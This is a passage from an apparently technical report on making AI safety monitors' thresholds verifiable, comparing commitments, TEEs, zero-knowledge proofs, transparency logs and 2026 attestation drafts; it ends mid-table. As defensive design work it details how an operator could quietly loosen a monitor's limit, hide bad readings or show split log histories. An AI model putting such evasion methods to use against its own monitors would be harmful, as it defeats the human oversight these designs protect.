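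*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends this procedure for a different dispute, in which two parties each claim to have watermarked the same AI model. Before release, each claimant publishes a salted commitment to its detection threshold and calibration procedure, with an independent timestamp. In a dispute, each reveals the material to an auditor, who confirms that it matches the commitment and runs each detector with its original threshold. For a monitor, the operator would give A and s to the auditor, and the public would see only com. The auditor could then run all the verifier's checks, and everyone else could check the quote, the signatures and the dates.

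The readings and verdicts need the same protection. In the running example, if the published records show that 0.66 was judged good and 0.71 bad, a reader can infer that the threshold lies between them, and a few hundred more records would locate it almost exactly. The public records should therefore contain a salted commitment to each reading, and perhaps to each verdict, and only the auditor should see the committed values.

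This leaves the public dependent on the auditor for the verdicts. A zero-knowledge proof can reduce that dependence. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and here the statement would be that there are an artefact A, a reading r and salts s and s′ for which

com = H(s ‖ A), com_r = H(s′ ‖ r) and V(A, r) = v

The verifier would learn the verdict v but neither the threshold nor the reading. *ZK-SenseLM* builds the registered threshold into its proof in this way, so changing the threshold on the device makes the proof invalid. It also ties each proof to a time and a nonce, so an operator cannot reuse an old proof.

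The amount of computation depends on how much the proof has to cover. If a TEE has already signed the commitment to the reading, the proof needs only two hashes and a comparison. A proof that replaces the TEE must cover every multiplication the monitor used to compute its score, and a monitor that is a language model uses billions. Kiri and colleagues consider the overhead of cryptographic methods too high for small devices. *ZK-SenseLM* makes its model provable by rounding the model's numbers and putting its non-linear functions and thresholds into a standard form. The proof then applies to the rounded model, which may give a different verdict than the original would on a reading close to the limit.

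A TEE can keep the threshold secret with much less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. The monitor reads A in encrypted memory, computes the verdict and signs only com, com_r and v. The public can use the launch measurement to identify the code that did this. The relying party must then trust the chip maker, whereas with a zero-knowledge proof it would have to trust only mathematics. A TEE is probably the sensible choice for an operator that already runs its monitor in one, since the readings already depend on the same hardware.

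## Theory: what an append-only audit log adds and what it cannot show

A signature identifies who signed a file, but not what else that key has signed. An operator can sign one calibration artefact with a limit of 0.70 for a regulator and another with 0.85 for a customer, both for the same Monday, and both signatures will be valid. It can also write Sunday's date into a file made on Friday, or withhold the records of three bad hours and hand over the rest. Mih (2026) observes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an individual's draft for the IETF, that a relying party cannot tell "an honest archive from a curated one". Having an outside party date each artefact solves part of the problem, but relying parties must then trust that party's records, which an append-only log lets them check.

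### From a chain to a tree

The simplest such log is a hash chain. Whoever keeps it hashes each new entry dᵢ together with the previous result:

gᵢ = H(gᵢ₋₁ ‖ dᵢ)

Changing entry 3 changes g₃ and every later value, so anyone who noted g₈ last week can detect the change. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking time-stamps this way so that even the time-stamping service could not insert a backdated document. The monitor's signed records already form a chain, since each contains the hash of the one before.

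Cutting off the end of a chain leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An operator can therefore hand over only the first of the five records, with its reading of 0.62, and present a valid chain that leaves out the bad hour. Checking is also slow, because proving that entry 3 belongs to a chain of a million entries takes nearly a million hashes.

A Merkle tree is much faster to check because it combines hashes in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, hash an entry as H(0 ‖ d) and a pair as H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Eight entries, d0 to d7, give this tree:

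```
                      root
              /                  \
           h0-3                  h4-7
         /      \              /      \
      h01        h23        h45        h67
     /   \      /   \      /   \      /   \
    h0   h1    h2   h3    h4   h5    h6   h7
```

Suppose d5 is the artefact with the limit of 0.70, registered on a Sunday, and d7 is the one with 0.85, registered a week later. To prove that d5 is in the log, its keeper supplies three hashes: h4, h67 and h0-3. The reader hashes d5 to get h5 and then computes

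h45 = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5)

h4-7 = H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67)

root = H(1 ‖ h0-3 ‖ h4-7)

If the result equals the published root, d5 is in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof, and in a log of a million entries it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. It doesn't rule out a contradictory artefact elsewhere in the log, so a reader who is worried about one has to check every entry for that monitor.

A consistency proof compares two states of the log. On the Sunday it had six entries, and its root was H(1 ‖ h0-3 ‖ h45). For a reader who kept that root, the log's keeper now supplies h0-3, h45 and h67, and the reader checks that

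old root = H(1 ‖ h0-3 ‖ h45)

new root = H(1 ‖ h0-3 ‖ H(1 ‖ h45 ‖ h67))

Together, the two lines show that the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order, and that the log has only grown. If the keeper had replaced 0.70 with 0.85 in d5, h45 would be different and no choice of hashes would satisfy both lines. According to Laurie and colleagues, such a proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes for n entries, which is 21 for a million.

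They note that their tree is essentially one that Crosby and Wallach had proposed for tamper-evident logging. Certificate Transparency uses this kind of log for the certificates that identify websites. Browsers can refuse a certificate without a log's signed timestamp, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. The comparison with thresholds is imperfect because a site owner can recognise a false certificate at once, but nobody can recognise a bad threshold just by looking at it. For calibration, a log is mainly useful for establishing the order of events.

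### SCITT and its signed receipts

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) generalises Certificate Transparency to other kinds of signed statements. The IETF published the architecture, RFC 9943, in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track. The companion document on programming interfaces was still in the RFC Editor's queue in late August, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

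In the registration process that Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which consists of an inclusion proof and the service's signature on the root. (*AIR v1* uses "receipt" for the record of a single inference, so "log receipt" is clearer.) Their example proof, for the last entry in a log of eight, contains three hashes, which would be h6, h45 and h0-3 in the tree above. According to *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, the verifier first recomputes the root from the entry and the proof, then checks the signature on that root. The verifier can do this without a connection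 to the service.

The registration policy raises the same problem as a threshold, because a service that could rewrite it later could justify any past decision. Birkholz and colleagues therefore require the service to log the policy and apply the most recently logged version. It must also give auditors enough information to repeat each check under the policy that applied at the time. The service may change its policy at any time, but auditors still judge an old entry by the old policy. A relying party needs old verdicts to be judged the same way.

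### A log of calibration changes

Regulators of scales and fuel pumps have faced a similar problem, since a shopkeeper gains from an adjustment that no inspector notices. OIML's *General requirements for software controlled measuring instruments* (2023), a guide from the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, defines an audit trail as a continuous, time-stamped record of events such as changes to an instrument's parameters. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, tells inspectors that audit trails are an alternative to lead and wire seals. WELMEC's *Risk-Based Approach to Software Examination* (2026), a European guide, gives the example of a rule that protects both the parameters and the evidence of an intervention.

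Ordinary industrial software can be less strict. WinCC OA's *Detailed information on the Audit Trail panel* describes a function that records the old value, the new value and the reason when someone changes a set point or threshold. But the software does not add these changes to the audit trail automatically, so a programmer must call the function, and the reason can be left blank.

An entry for an AI monitor should make the reason compulsory and include enough detail to test it. This is how the invented operator might record its move from 0.70 to 0.85:

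| Field | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Monitor of one named service | Collect every change to that monitor |
| Old hash | c₁, the artefact with 0.70 | Spot two entries that replace the same artefact |
| New hash | c₂, the artefact with 0.85 | Identify the file that judges later readings |
| Reason | 41 of the last 50 alarms were false, with a hash of the evidence | Ask for the evidence and test it |
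| Approver | Signatures of a safety officer and an outside auditor | Know whom to question |
| Effective time | Tuesday, 09:00 | Decide which readings the new limit covers |
| Registration time, added by the log | Monday, 09:00 | Check that the change came before its use |

The monitor can enforce the order itself if its code, inside the launch image, refuses any artefact that lacks a log receipt or whose effective time has not arrived. A service must not release a log receipt before registration, so the receipt proves that the artefact was registered before the monitor loaded it. The image should also contain the log's public key and the deployment's name. Otherwise the operator could register a convenient artefact in a second log, or under another name, and use that log receipt. The check requires only a few hashes and a signature verification each time an artefact loads.

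Suppose the five readings fall between 09:00 and 13:00 on a Monday. If the operator registers the limit of 0.85 a week later and backdates it to that Monday, a reader can see from the registration and effective times that the change was retroactive. But an operator who sees the 0.71 at 10:00 could register the new limit at 10:20 and make it effective at 10:30. The readings of 0.78 and 0.83 would then pass under a limit that was in force before either was taken, and every check on hashes and dates would succeed. A reader could detect this only by putting readings and changes on one timeline, where the limit rises 30 minutes after a bad reading. If looser limits required a day's notice, all three hours would still have counted as bad. An urgent tightening shouldn't have to wait, so a lower limit could take effect immediately, provided nothing else in the artefact changes.

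An operator who loosens a limit just after a bad reading may be acting in good faith, because false alarms are a legitimate reason to recalibrate. Suppose bad readings occur on one day in ten, and an operator has loosened its limit six times, always on the day after a bad reading. If the changes were unrelated to the readings, this would happen about once in a million cases. The readings therefore almost certainly prompted the changes, but only the evidence behind the operator's stated reason can show whether the alarms were false. The log cannot show this because, as Birkholz and colleagues say, registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement.

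A timeline must include the readings as well as the changes, and a busy service may produce millions of readings a day. Mih proposes that the operator keep the detailed log private and send outsiders only the number of entries and the log's signed head, a hash that commits to all of them. The operator declares a maximum interval between heads so that outsiders can notice a missing one. An outsider then knows only that an entry existed by the time of the first head that covers it. With hourly heads and a five-minute delay, the operator has up to 65 minutes to see a bad reading and place a new limit before it in the log. That delay is acceptable for readings signed inside a TEE, but calibration changes should go straight to an outside service.

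### Records that nobody entered

A log proves what someone entered but does not prove that they entered everything. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can submit some statements and withhold others. Mih adds that a log cannot prove that its operator keeps no other logs.

A counter exposes some omissions. If the monitor numbers its records, a reader who receives 1,002 and 1,004 can ask for 1,003. But a counter in a TEE's ordinary memory returns to zero on restart, so an operator could restart the monitor after an hour of records it wants to hide and reuse their numbers. OIML defines an event counter as one that nobody can reset, and a monitor would need something similar in a security chip or an outside service. Hardware counters are often slow, and their memory can wear out, so the monitor might use one only to number its starts, and count the records after each start in ordinary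 memory. Record (17, 1003) would be the 1,003rd record after the 17th start.

That still leaves the end of each run unprotected. The operator can cut the power after the monitor computes 0.83 but before the record leaves the machine. The next record is (18, 1), and nobody can tell how many records the 17th run produced. A relying party can treat any run without a signed closing record as unverified from its last record until the next start, but honest operators then lose some good verdicts whenever a machine crashes.

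Numbering also fails if the operator sends some users to a second copy of the model that has no monitor. An auditor can look for this by sending unannounced requests, keeping the signed acknowledgement that comes with each answer, and later demanding the matching record and its inclusion proof. In Certificate Transparency, similarly, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp can demand proof of inclusion, and Laurie and colleagues treat a failure to provide it as evidence that the log is misbehaving. If the operator omits a random share q of requests, the chance that n test requests all appear in the log is

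(1 − q)ⁿ

With 1% missing, 300 tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. With 0.1% missing, it takes about 3,000.

An operator who withholds only the bad records would pass all of these tests if the test requests were harmless, so the auditor must include requests that score above 0.70. If the operator hides a tenth of the records of those requests, 29 such requests give a 95% chance of catching it. But the auditor has to send these harmful-looking requests from accounts that the operator doesn't recognise as the auditor's, and the operator may legitimately block those accounts. The auditor also needs the acknowledgements, because without them the operator can say that a request never arrived.

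### Two histories of one log

Whoever runs a log can keep two versions of it. They could show the regulator a threshold of 0.70 in d5 and the customer 0.85, and still produce valid consistency proofs as each version grows. Laurie and colleagues concede that this defeats their auditing mechanisms, so users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses reduce that trust. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness countersigns a log's head only after checking that the head is consistent with those the witness signed before. The witness does not examine the entries, so it does not endorse a threshold by signing. One witness can show that the version it sees is append-only, but a contributor to the mailing list of the transparency-log project Sigsum (2022) pointed out that the signature means only that nobody has presented a split view to that witness.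 Ruling out a second version of the log takes several independent witnesses.

If there are M witnesses and readers require N signatures on each head, two conflicting heads need 2N signatures in total, so at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses, a single dishonest one could make a split possible if readers require three signatures, but it would take three if they require four. The stricter rule is more fragile, because readers would stop accepting new heads if two witnesses went offline, and a new calibration would have to wait.

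This arithmetic assumes that the witnesses are independent. Transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing. But one team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and all the devices rely on its reputation. Mih gives no credit for a witness run by the log's own operator. Software can also miscount confirmations. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for verifying software signatures. When a user required confirmation from several logs, versions before 1.2.0 could count several confirmations from one log separately, so a single compromised log could meet the requirement.

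A witness needs little infrastructure. The documentation on pkg.go.dev describes one as a web service that stores log heads in a small database. Finding organisations to run witnesses that have no stake in the operator's success is probably harder. Witnesses should keep every head they receive, not just the latest, as Mih recommends. Birkholz and colleagues allow a service whose signing key was stolen to roll back its log to a point before the theft. Old heads would reveal that entries had disappeared, but not what they contained.

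Users can also compare what the log shows them with what it shows others. In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) propose that users of encrypted messengers do this through the messaging system itself. Customers of an AI service rarely exchange messages through it, so witnesses suit AI services better.

### Secret entries and lost files

Birkholz and colleagues let an issuer register a hash in place of a statement that is too large or sensitive to send. A salted commitment does this safely for a secret threshold. But the public then learns only that the operator changed its calibration on a certain date, not whether the limit rose to 0.85 or fell to 0.65.

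The number of changes may still be visible. Steele and colleagues warn that a receipt can reveal a log's length, so in a log of breach notices each receipt would show how many breaches came before. Revealing the length is useful in a calibration log, where frequent changes are a reason to ask questions. Mih mentions padding a log with reserved entries to hide its size, but a calibration log should forbid this because it would hide the number of changes.

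An auditor with access to the secret files could publish whether each change loosened or tightened the monitor. The public would depend on the auditor's honesty, and someone would have to pay for the work. Alternatively, the operator could reveal each artefact and its salt six months after replacing it. Anyone could then check the old verdicts, but attackers would learn roughly where the current limit is, and relying parties would have acted on the verdicts long before they could check them.

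An operator cannot disclose a file it has deleted, and nobody can recover the file from the hash in the log. Operators should therefore be required to keep the artefacts, their salts, the monitor versions and the readings for as long as anyone may dispute a verdict. If an artefact is missing, its verdict should count as unverified, so that deleting the artefact never helps the operator.

A million readings a day, at 300 bytes each, take up only about 110 gigabytes a year. The users' requests are larger and often private, and keeping them may conflict with a promise to delete them. But an auditor can't rescore a request that has been deleted. One compromise is for the operator to keep encrypted copies of the requests behind bad readings and of a random sample of the rest, chosen by a rule it registers in advance.

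## Document evidence: what specifications and providers bind in 2026

To expose a changed threshold, a signed record has to tie together the reading, the calibration artefact and the verdict. Four designs published in 2026 cover enough of this to compare. Two are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months. The third is MITRE's public review draft, and the fourth is a specification that its author published alone. None is a finished standard. A specification shows what its author intends, not how a working system performs, but comparing these four field by field can show whether any signed field changes when an operator raises the limit from 0.70 to 0.85.

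### A receipt with no field for the threshold

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) sets out the July version of AIR v1, in which software inside the TEE signs one receipt per inference request. Each receipt has 16 required fields and 2 optional ones. The strongest fields are hashes of the model files, the request, the response and the platform's attestation quote. A customer who kept the response can hash it and compare the result with the receipt. An auditor with a trusted hash of the model can check the model in the same way.

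The field closest to a threshold is `policy_version`, a free-text label such as "policy-2026.02". Tsyrulnikov marks it as informational and lists no method for it in a table of how outsiders could check each field. An operator could therefore edit the policy and keep the label. No field holds a monitor's score or verdict, so the receipt for a request that scored 0.71 would show only that the model answered it.

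An operator could also replace the monitor or switch it off without invalidating a receipt, as long as the launch measurement does not cover it. Under the same condition, the operator could change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, or the system prompt, if the software adds it after hashing the request. Tsyrulnikov lists decoding settings such as temperature as candidates for a later version, but warns that outsiders generally could not confirm them by rerunning the model, because GPUs do not reproduce its output bit for bit. A threshold would be easier to check, since anyone with the reading and the artefact can repeat the comparison. The artefact's hash, the reading and the verdict would add about 50 bytes to a receipt that is typically under a kilobyte.

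Operators cannot add these fields themselves, because verifiers must reject any receipt with a field they do not recognise. This rule stops attackers from adding claims that a careless verifier might accept. But an operator could write the artefact's hash into `policy_version`, since the hash takes 64 characters and the field's recommended limit is 1,024 bytes. It could also list the artefact among the configuration files in the manifest that the model hash can cover. Changing the threshold would then change the model hash, just as a new model would, and a verifier expecting the old hash would reject the receipt. The present format allows either convention, but the draft requires neither, so a relying party would have to know which one the operator had adopted.

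The software usually obtains one attestation quote when it starts, and every later receipt contains the hash of that quote. Tsyrulnikov points out that a valid receipt therefore shows that a key tied to the attested software signed it, but not when the inference took place.

This weakens the method of recording thresholds in a runtime register. Suppose the monitor starts at 09:00 with a limit of 0.70 and the software obtains its quote. At 10:20 the monitor loads a limit of 0.85 and extends the register. The register values in a receipt must match the quote byte for byte, so later receipts either repeat the 09:00 value or fail the check. To record the change, the software would need a fresh quote each time it loaded an artefact. On Intel's platform, receipts can also omit the registers that applications extend, so a verifier must require them.

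The receipts contain no GPU evidence. In February 2026 Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, produced a receipt on a Google Cloud machine whose NVIDIA H100 supported confidential computing, but it covered only the Intel processor. Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting such a receipt as proof about the GPU. A large classifier normally runs on a GPU, so a score of 0.71 could come from hardware the receipt does not cover.

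Cyntrisec's software enforces the whole chain from signing key to quote only on AWS's enclaves. On the Intel-based platforms, it splits the evidence between two documents, and the draft's rules treat receipts from those platforms as signed logs, not as proof that a TEE produced them.

### Readings and limits in one token

*The Model Attestation Interface (MAI-1)* (Fields, 2026) puts a block of certified thresholds in the same signed token as the hardware evidence, the hash of the model's weights, a block of readings and a green, yellow or red status. Fields argues that any verifier can then confirm the status independently, which prevents "self-grading", where the party claiming to comply also defines the criteria.

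Suppose the token had a field for the invented monitor's score. Monday's token would then record a reading of 0.78, a limit of 0.70 and a status of red, and an operator could not change the limit a week later without breaking the signature. Every answer also comes with a decision receipt, which contains a hash of the output, a hash of the token and the status at the time. Customers would therefore hold copies of the old verdict. (The decision receipt has no hash of the request, so an auditor could not use it to confirm which request to rescore.)

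But an operator that had chosen 0.85 from the start would produce a token with a reading of 0.78, a limit of 0.85 and a status of green. The signature would be valid and the comparison correct, even though the operator had set the limit it claimed to meet. If the operator had used 0.70 the month before, a relying party that kept an old token would see that the limit had risen, but not whether anyone else had agreed to the change.

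The claim about self-grading therefore holds only if someone other than the operator certifies the thresholds. In the architecture overview, Fields writes that an "authorities" entry links each metric to the body that certified its limits, but the token definition has no such entry. It lists the thresholds as plain numbers, signed with the key in the operator's TEE. Even if the entry existed, naming the certifier would prove little unless the certifier also signed the thresholds with its own key.

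Fields defines three levels of conformance. The lowest allows the operator to attest itself, without a TEE. The two higher levels require an independent service to verify the tokens and an independent laboratory to test the system, and Fields again says that this eliminates self-grading. But the listed tests check only whether the token is well formed, whether its status follows from its numbers and, at the highest level, whether the system detects simulated breaches and rejects replayed tokens. None of them checks who chose the limit or whether it is sensible. The model contract for business customers requires a new test report after a material change to the architecture, model version or deployment configuration, but does not mention thresholds.

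The token also leaves out much of the calibration artefact. It includes the entropy of the model's outputs but not the length of the sliding window used to calculate it, and it includes drift but doesn't identify the reference sample used to measure it. If an operator swapped the reference sample to cut the drift from 0.044 to 0.009, as in the earlier example, the token would show 0.009, an unchanged limit of 0.02 and a green status. The token also omits how long a breach must last before the drift status turns from yellow to red, so a verifier with only one token can't always confirm the colour.

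Some of the metrics suit training better than inference. The gradient-stability metric is the largest Lyapunov exponent of the model's parameters, the rate at which small differences in them grow over time. Parameters change during training, but a model that only answers requests normally has fixed ones, so there is nothing to measure. The metric is still a required field, and under Fields's rules a token missing a required field is invalid.

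The token must also include a security-level field, which Fields attributes to the IETF's published token standard. According to Tsyrulnikov, the working group removed that field before publication because a device's claim about its own security proves nothing. The same objection applies to an operator's claim about its own threshold.

MAI-1 has a single author, Fields, and reports no experiments. Its cover describes it as part of a "patent family". The public version omits the method for setting the entropy limit from validation data and the algorithm that joins the three parts of the token into a hash tree. Without that algorithm, an outsider cannot recompute the hash that a decision receipt cites. Fields acknowledges other limitations, including that a model can discriminate systematically while passing every check. MAI-1 is useful mainly for the idea of putting the reading and the limit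 under one signature.

### Hashing the settings file

In the MITRE framework, Spina and colleagues instead check the software and its settings against expected hashes. They divide the evidence into three layers. The platform layer shows that the TEE is genuine and its firmware is current. The image layer shows that the loaded software is the intended software. The runtime layer covers the behaviour of the kernel and applications, which the system checks repeatedly. The first two layers can only pass or fail, while the third can also raise an alert. If any active layer fails, the whole machine fails, and no party can change that rule.

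The expected hashes for the image layer form a "composite baseline", supplied partly by the platform vendor and partly by the customer. The vendor's part includes the monitoring agents, and the customer cannot override it. The appraiser must keep the two parts separate, for instance by requiring different signing keys. This would stop an operator from replacing a vendor's monitor with a more lenient one. But the operator still sets the runtime limits, so the framework protects the monitoring program more strictly than the threshold the program applies.

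Its controls for AI come closer to protecting thresholds. Spina and colleagues want the system to hash guardrail settings (system prompts, filter rules and safety policies) as it loads them and compare the hashes with the baseline. They recommend keeping these settings in separate files, because settings embedded in the program share one hash with everything else in the container. If a filter-rules file contained the limit of 0.70, changing the limit to 0.85 would change the file's hash and the image layer would fail.

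That works only if the operator cannot also change the expected hash. The framework does not assign guardrail files to either half of the baseline, but a filter would normally belong in the application half, which the operator supplies. The operator could then update the file and its expected hash together.

The same draft contains a better arrangement for AI systems that look up documents while answering. The platform restricts the permitted sources, and the customer can authorise further sources within those restrictions but cannot override them. A regulator could similarly set a maximum threshold of 0.70 and let the operator choose any lower one. Honest operators could still tighten their monitoring without asking permission.

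The appraiser applies the limits, so its settings need the same treatment. Spina and colleagues advise adding a hash of the appraiser's reference values, enabled checks and thresholds to the image evidence. This hash is similar to the hash c in the protocol described earlier. But the advice appears only in a chapter of optional guidance.

Following the framework would not by itself inform outsiders, because the appraiser keeps the evidence inside the trusted boundary. The signature on each published event covers the machine's identity, its status, a counter and the time, but not the reading or the hash of the settings. If the operator raises the limit, a status of "fail" can become "pass" with no other sign of the change. The framework's access list allows the operator to see all the runtime evidence, but the end user little more than the overall status.

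### Whether the old verdict survives

A design that hides the threshold can still prevent after-the-fact reclassification if it preserves the verdicts. A component called the publisher sends verdicts to the outside world, and an attacker who controls it might suppress failures or replay old passes. Spina and colleagues discuss this threat under the heading "lying publisher" and propose three defences. The publisher forwards results signed with keys it does not hold. A relying party treats silence as a reason for distrust, by default after two minutes, which is twice the reporting interval. The system also enters every result in a public append-only log, so that false reporting can be detected by comparing the log with the publisher's messages.

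Suppose the invented monitor's bad hours had led to failures under this framework. If the operator then regenerated the week's report with a limit of 0.85, the report would contradict the log, which would still contain the failures. A relying party could detect the contradiction without knowing the threshold, the reading or the artefact. This is probably the most practical protection against reclassification in the four designs, since it needs only a log of verdicts and someone to read it.

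It does not protect against a limit that the operator raised beforehand. The appraiser would compute a pass, the publisher would report it truthfully and the log would match. The operator could also leave the monitor in its learning period, so that bad readings never cause a failure.

Under the framework, a single failure revokes trust at once, and Spina and colleagues recommend withdrawing the machine's keys and deploying a replacement instead of repairing it. These are sensible responses to a compromised kernel. But if a harmfulness score can also trigger them, every false alarm takes a machine out of service, so an operator acting in good faith will want a high limit on the score.

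AIR receipts preserve less. Each has a sequence number that should rise by one, but the count restarts when the software does, a compromised program can sign any number, and a gap does not make a receipt invalid. Tsyrulnikov's draft forbids verifiers to rely on the number alone to detect replayed receipts. They must use the receipt's unique identifier or a nonce, and a nonce shows freshness only to the party that sent it. An auditor who arrives a week later has no proof of freshness and cannot tell whether the operator has handed over every receipt. The draft leaves both problems to an outside log that it does not define.

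The other Internet-Draft, *AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026), covers an organisation's conduct over months instead of single readings. Hillier's company, Certisyn, would have an approved partner examine evidence in eight areas, including controls on prompts and outputs and the response to incidents and drift. The partner would then issue an attestation and record its hash on a public ledger. The highest of three levels requires at least twelve consecutive months of evidence. An attestation stays on record after a newer one replaces it or the issuer revokes it, so nobody can change an earlier result unnoticed.

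Hillier is stricter than Fields about who can issue an attestation. The issuer cannot also be the vendor, integrator or operator of the systems it examines. However, the draft declares "scoring methodology, and calibration logic" out of scope. It requires that the same claims and evidence, processed under the same protocol version, always give the same attestation. But this does little for an outsider who cannot see the method, and a new version could change the scoring.

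A relying party needs both a published limit and an independent evaluator. MAI-1 publishes the limit but does not establish who set it, and the Certisyn draft provides an independent evaluator whose criteria are unknown. Hillier also requires a new ledger entry after each material change to the controls on prompts and outputs, but does not specify whether moving a threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would be material.

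### What providers offer

This matters to customers only if AI providers offer attested inference. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, surveys twenty mechanisms for governing inference and rates each on a four-point scale. Its author, Samar Ansari, used academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, AWS's Bedrock. Where the sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

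A second rater assessed seven of the twenty, agreed with the first on five, and differed by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when raters agree completely, was 0.53 unweighted and 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more. Seven items are too few for either figure to be reliable.

Fifteen of the survey's twenty mechanisms received the top rating, "currently deployable", which means that a major provider has the underlying technology in production, whether or not a regulator could rely on it. These include output filters, which all three of the closely studied providers offer, and reports of capability evaluations, which describe a provider's own tests and carry no independent or cryptographic proof. None of the twenty mechanisms can prove which threshold a filter used.

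The mechanisms closest to the schemes discussed here rank lower:

| Mechanism | Rating in *Beyond Training* | Rough time to deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that inference ran in a TEE | Near-term | 2 to 3 years |
| Hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires research and development | 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Requires research and development | 5 to 10 years |

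For the first of these, *Beyond Training* gives Google partial credit and the other providers none. Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines and runs an attestation service, but customers who call Gemini through Vertex AI get no attestation. AWS has enclaves but does not offer attested inference through Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference, although Anthropic helped write the 2025 design guide on the subject. *Beyond Training* concludes that providers' product decisions are holding attested inference back, since the technology exists.

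A customer can get around this by renting a confidential machine and running an openly available model on it. But the customer then becomes the operator, and people affected by the model still need a way to check the customer's thresholds.

The five-to-ten-year estimate for output certificates looks too long for a basic certificate for each output, which seems to need engineering more than new research. Cyntrisec was already producing hardware-linked receipts for single inferences on rented cloud machines in February. Tsyrulnikov describes that software as a demonstration, and the receipts leave out the GPU, so it is still far from a commercial service for a large model.

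The provider findings come from documentation saved on 22 May 2026 and may not match what the companies offer in December. A company may also run inference in TEEs without documenting it. The survey does not rate smaller model companies such as Cohere, or WhatsApp's system, which a later section covers. It also omits Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, on the grounds that Azure mostly repackages OpenAI's product. The omission is reasonable for output filters, which come with the model, but less so for attestation, which depends on the cloud company's hardware.

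*Beyond Training* tests each mechanism against twelve combinations of role and capability, from a weak user to a state-level deployer (this report calls the deployer the operator). TEE attestation was adequate in two of the twelve, partly adequate in six and inadequate in one, and the other three did not apply. The paper finds that the high readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates. An operator that wants to reclassify its own bad readings is not cooperating, so the count of fifteen deployable mechanisms is little evidence that anyone could stop it.

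### What each design binds

The last two rows assume that the relying party has the signed records and, for the MITRE framework, the public log.

| | AIR, by Tsyrulnikov | MAI-1, by Fields | MITRE framework, by Spina and colleagues | Certisyn draft, by Hillier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the files | Hash of the weights | Integrity check at decryption | Provenance records |
| Request and response | Hashes of both | Hash of the response only | Neither | Logs, as evidence for the issuer |
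| Reading | No | Yes, for a fixed set of metrics | Stays inside the trusted boundary | Telemetry, as evidence for the issuer |
| Threshold | No, only a free-text label | Yes, as a number | Hash advised, but absent from published events | Out of scope |
| Time window and calibration data | No | No | Only if a hashed file contains them | Out of scope |
| Verdict | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the whole organisation |
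| Who sets the limit | Not specified | A certifier that the token does not identify | The operator, for runtime behaviour | Not specified, but the issuer is independent |
| Does a limit of 0.85 applied to old readings show? | No | Yes, old tokens still contain 0.70 | Yes, the log keeps the old verdicts | Only if the old attestation recorded the limit |
| Does a limit of 0.85 set in advance show? | No | Yes, beside earlier tokens | No | Only if the issuer treats it as material |

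## Experiments: prototypes that attest a check as well as a model

Five prototypes provide some evidence on questions that a specification can't answer, such as how long it takes to hash a large model, or what goes wrong when part of a safety filter runs on someone else's computer. Each prototype signs a statement about a check or its outcome, such as a benchmark score or a filter's decision, together with a statement about the model or machine behind it. To protect a threshold, a prototype would also have to sign the rule that separates a pass from a fail, and its authors would have to test it by changing that rule.

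### A benchmark inside an enclave

A model developer may refuse to give an auditor the model's weights, and the auditor may refuse to give the developer the test questions, which the developer could train on. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let both sides upload their secrets, encrypted, to a TEE that neither of them can look into. Their protocol has three steps:

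1. If the model is too large for the TEE, software inside a TEE compresses it by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The software signs the hashes of the original model M and the compressed model M_q.
2. A fresh TEE starts and publishes a quote containing its public key. The developer and the auditor check the quote and use the key to upload M_q, the audit code and the audit data. The TEE runs the audit, signs the hash of the model and the hash of the audit code and data together with the overall result R, and publishes the signed statement in a transparency log.
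3. To serve users, another TEE downloads the signed statements and shuts down if the model it receives has the wrong hash. With every answer x to a prompt p, it signs H(M), p, x and R.

A user then has evidence that the model answering today scored R on a particular audit.

The paper's text and pseudo-code differ on step 2. In the text, the signature binds the result to the model and the audit. The pseudo-code signs only the two hashes and publishes the result, R, separately, so if it were implemented literally, an operator could change a score from 51% to 71% and the signature would still be valid. The omission is an easy one to make, and here it is probably a slip, because the same listing also derives the auditor's key from the developer's message, which could not work.

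The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with four processor cores and no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They repeated the test on ordinary machines and on a GPU with the uncompressed model. Speeds and prices are given per token, which is a word or part of a word.

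| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 4 cores | Ordinary machine, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
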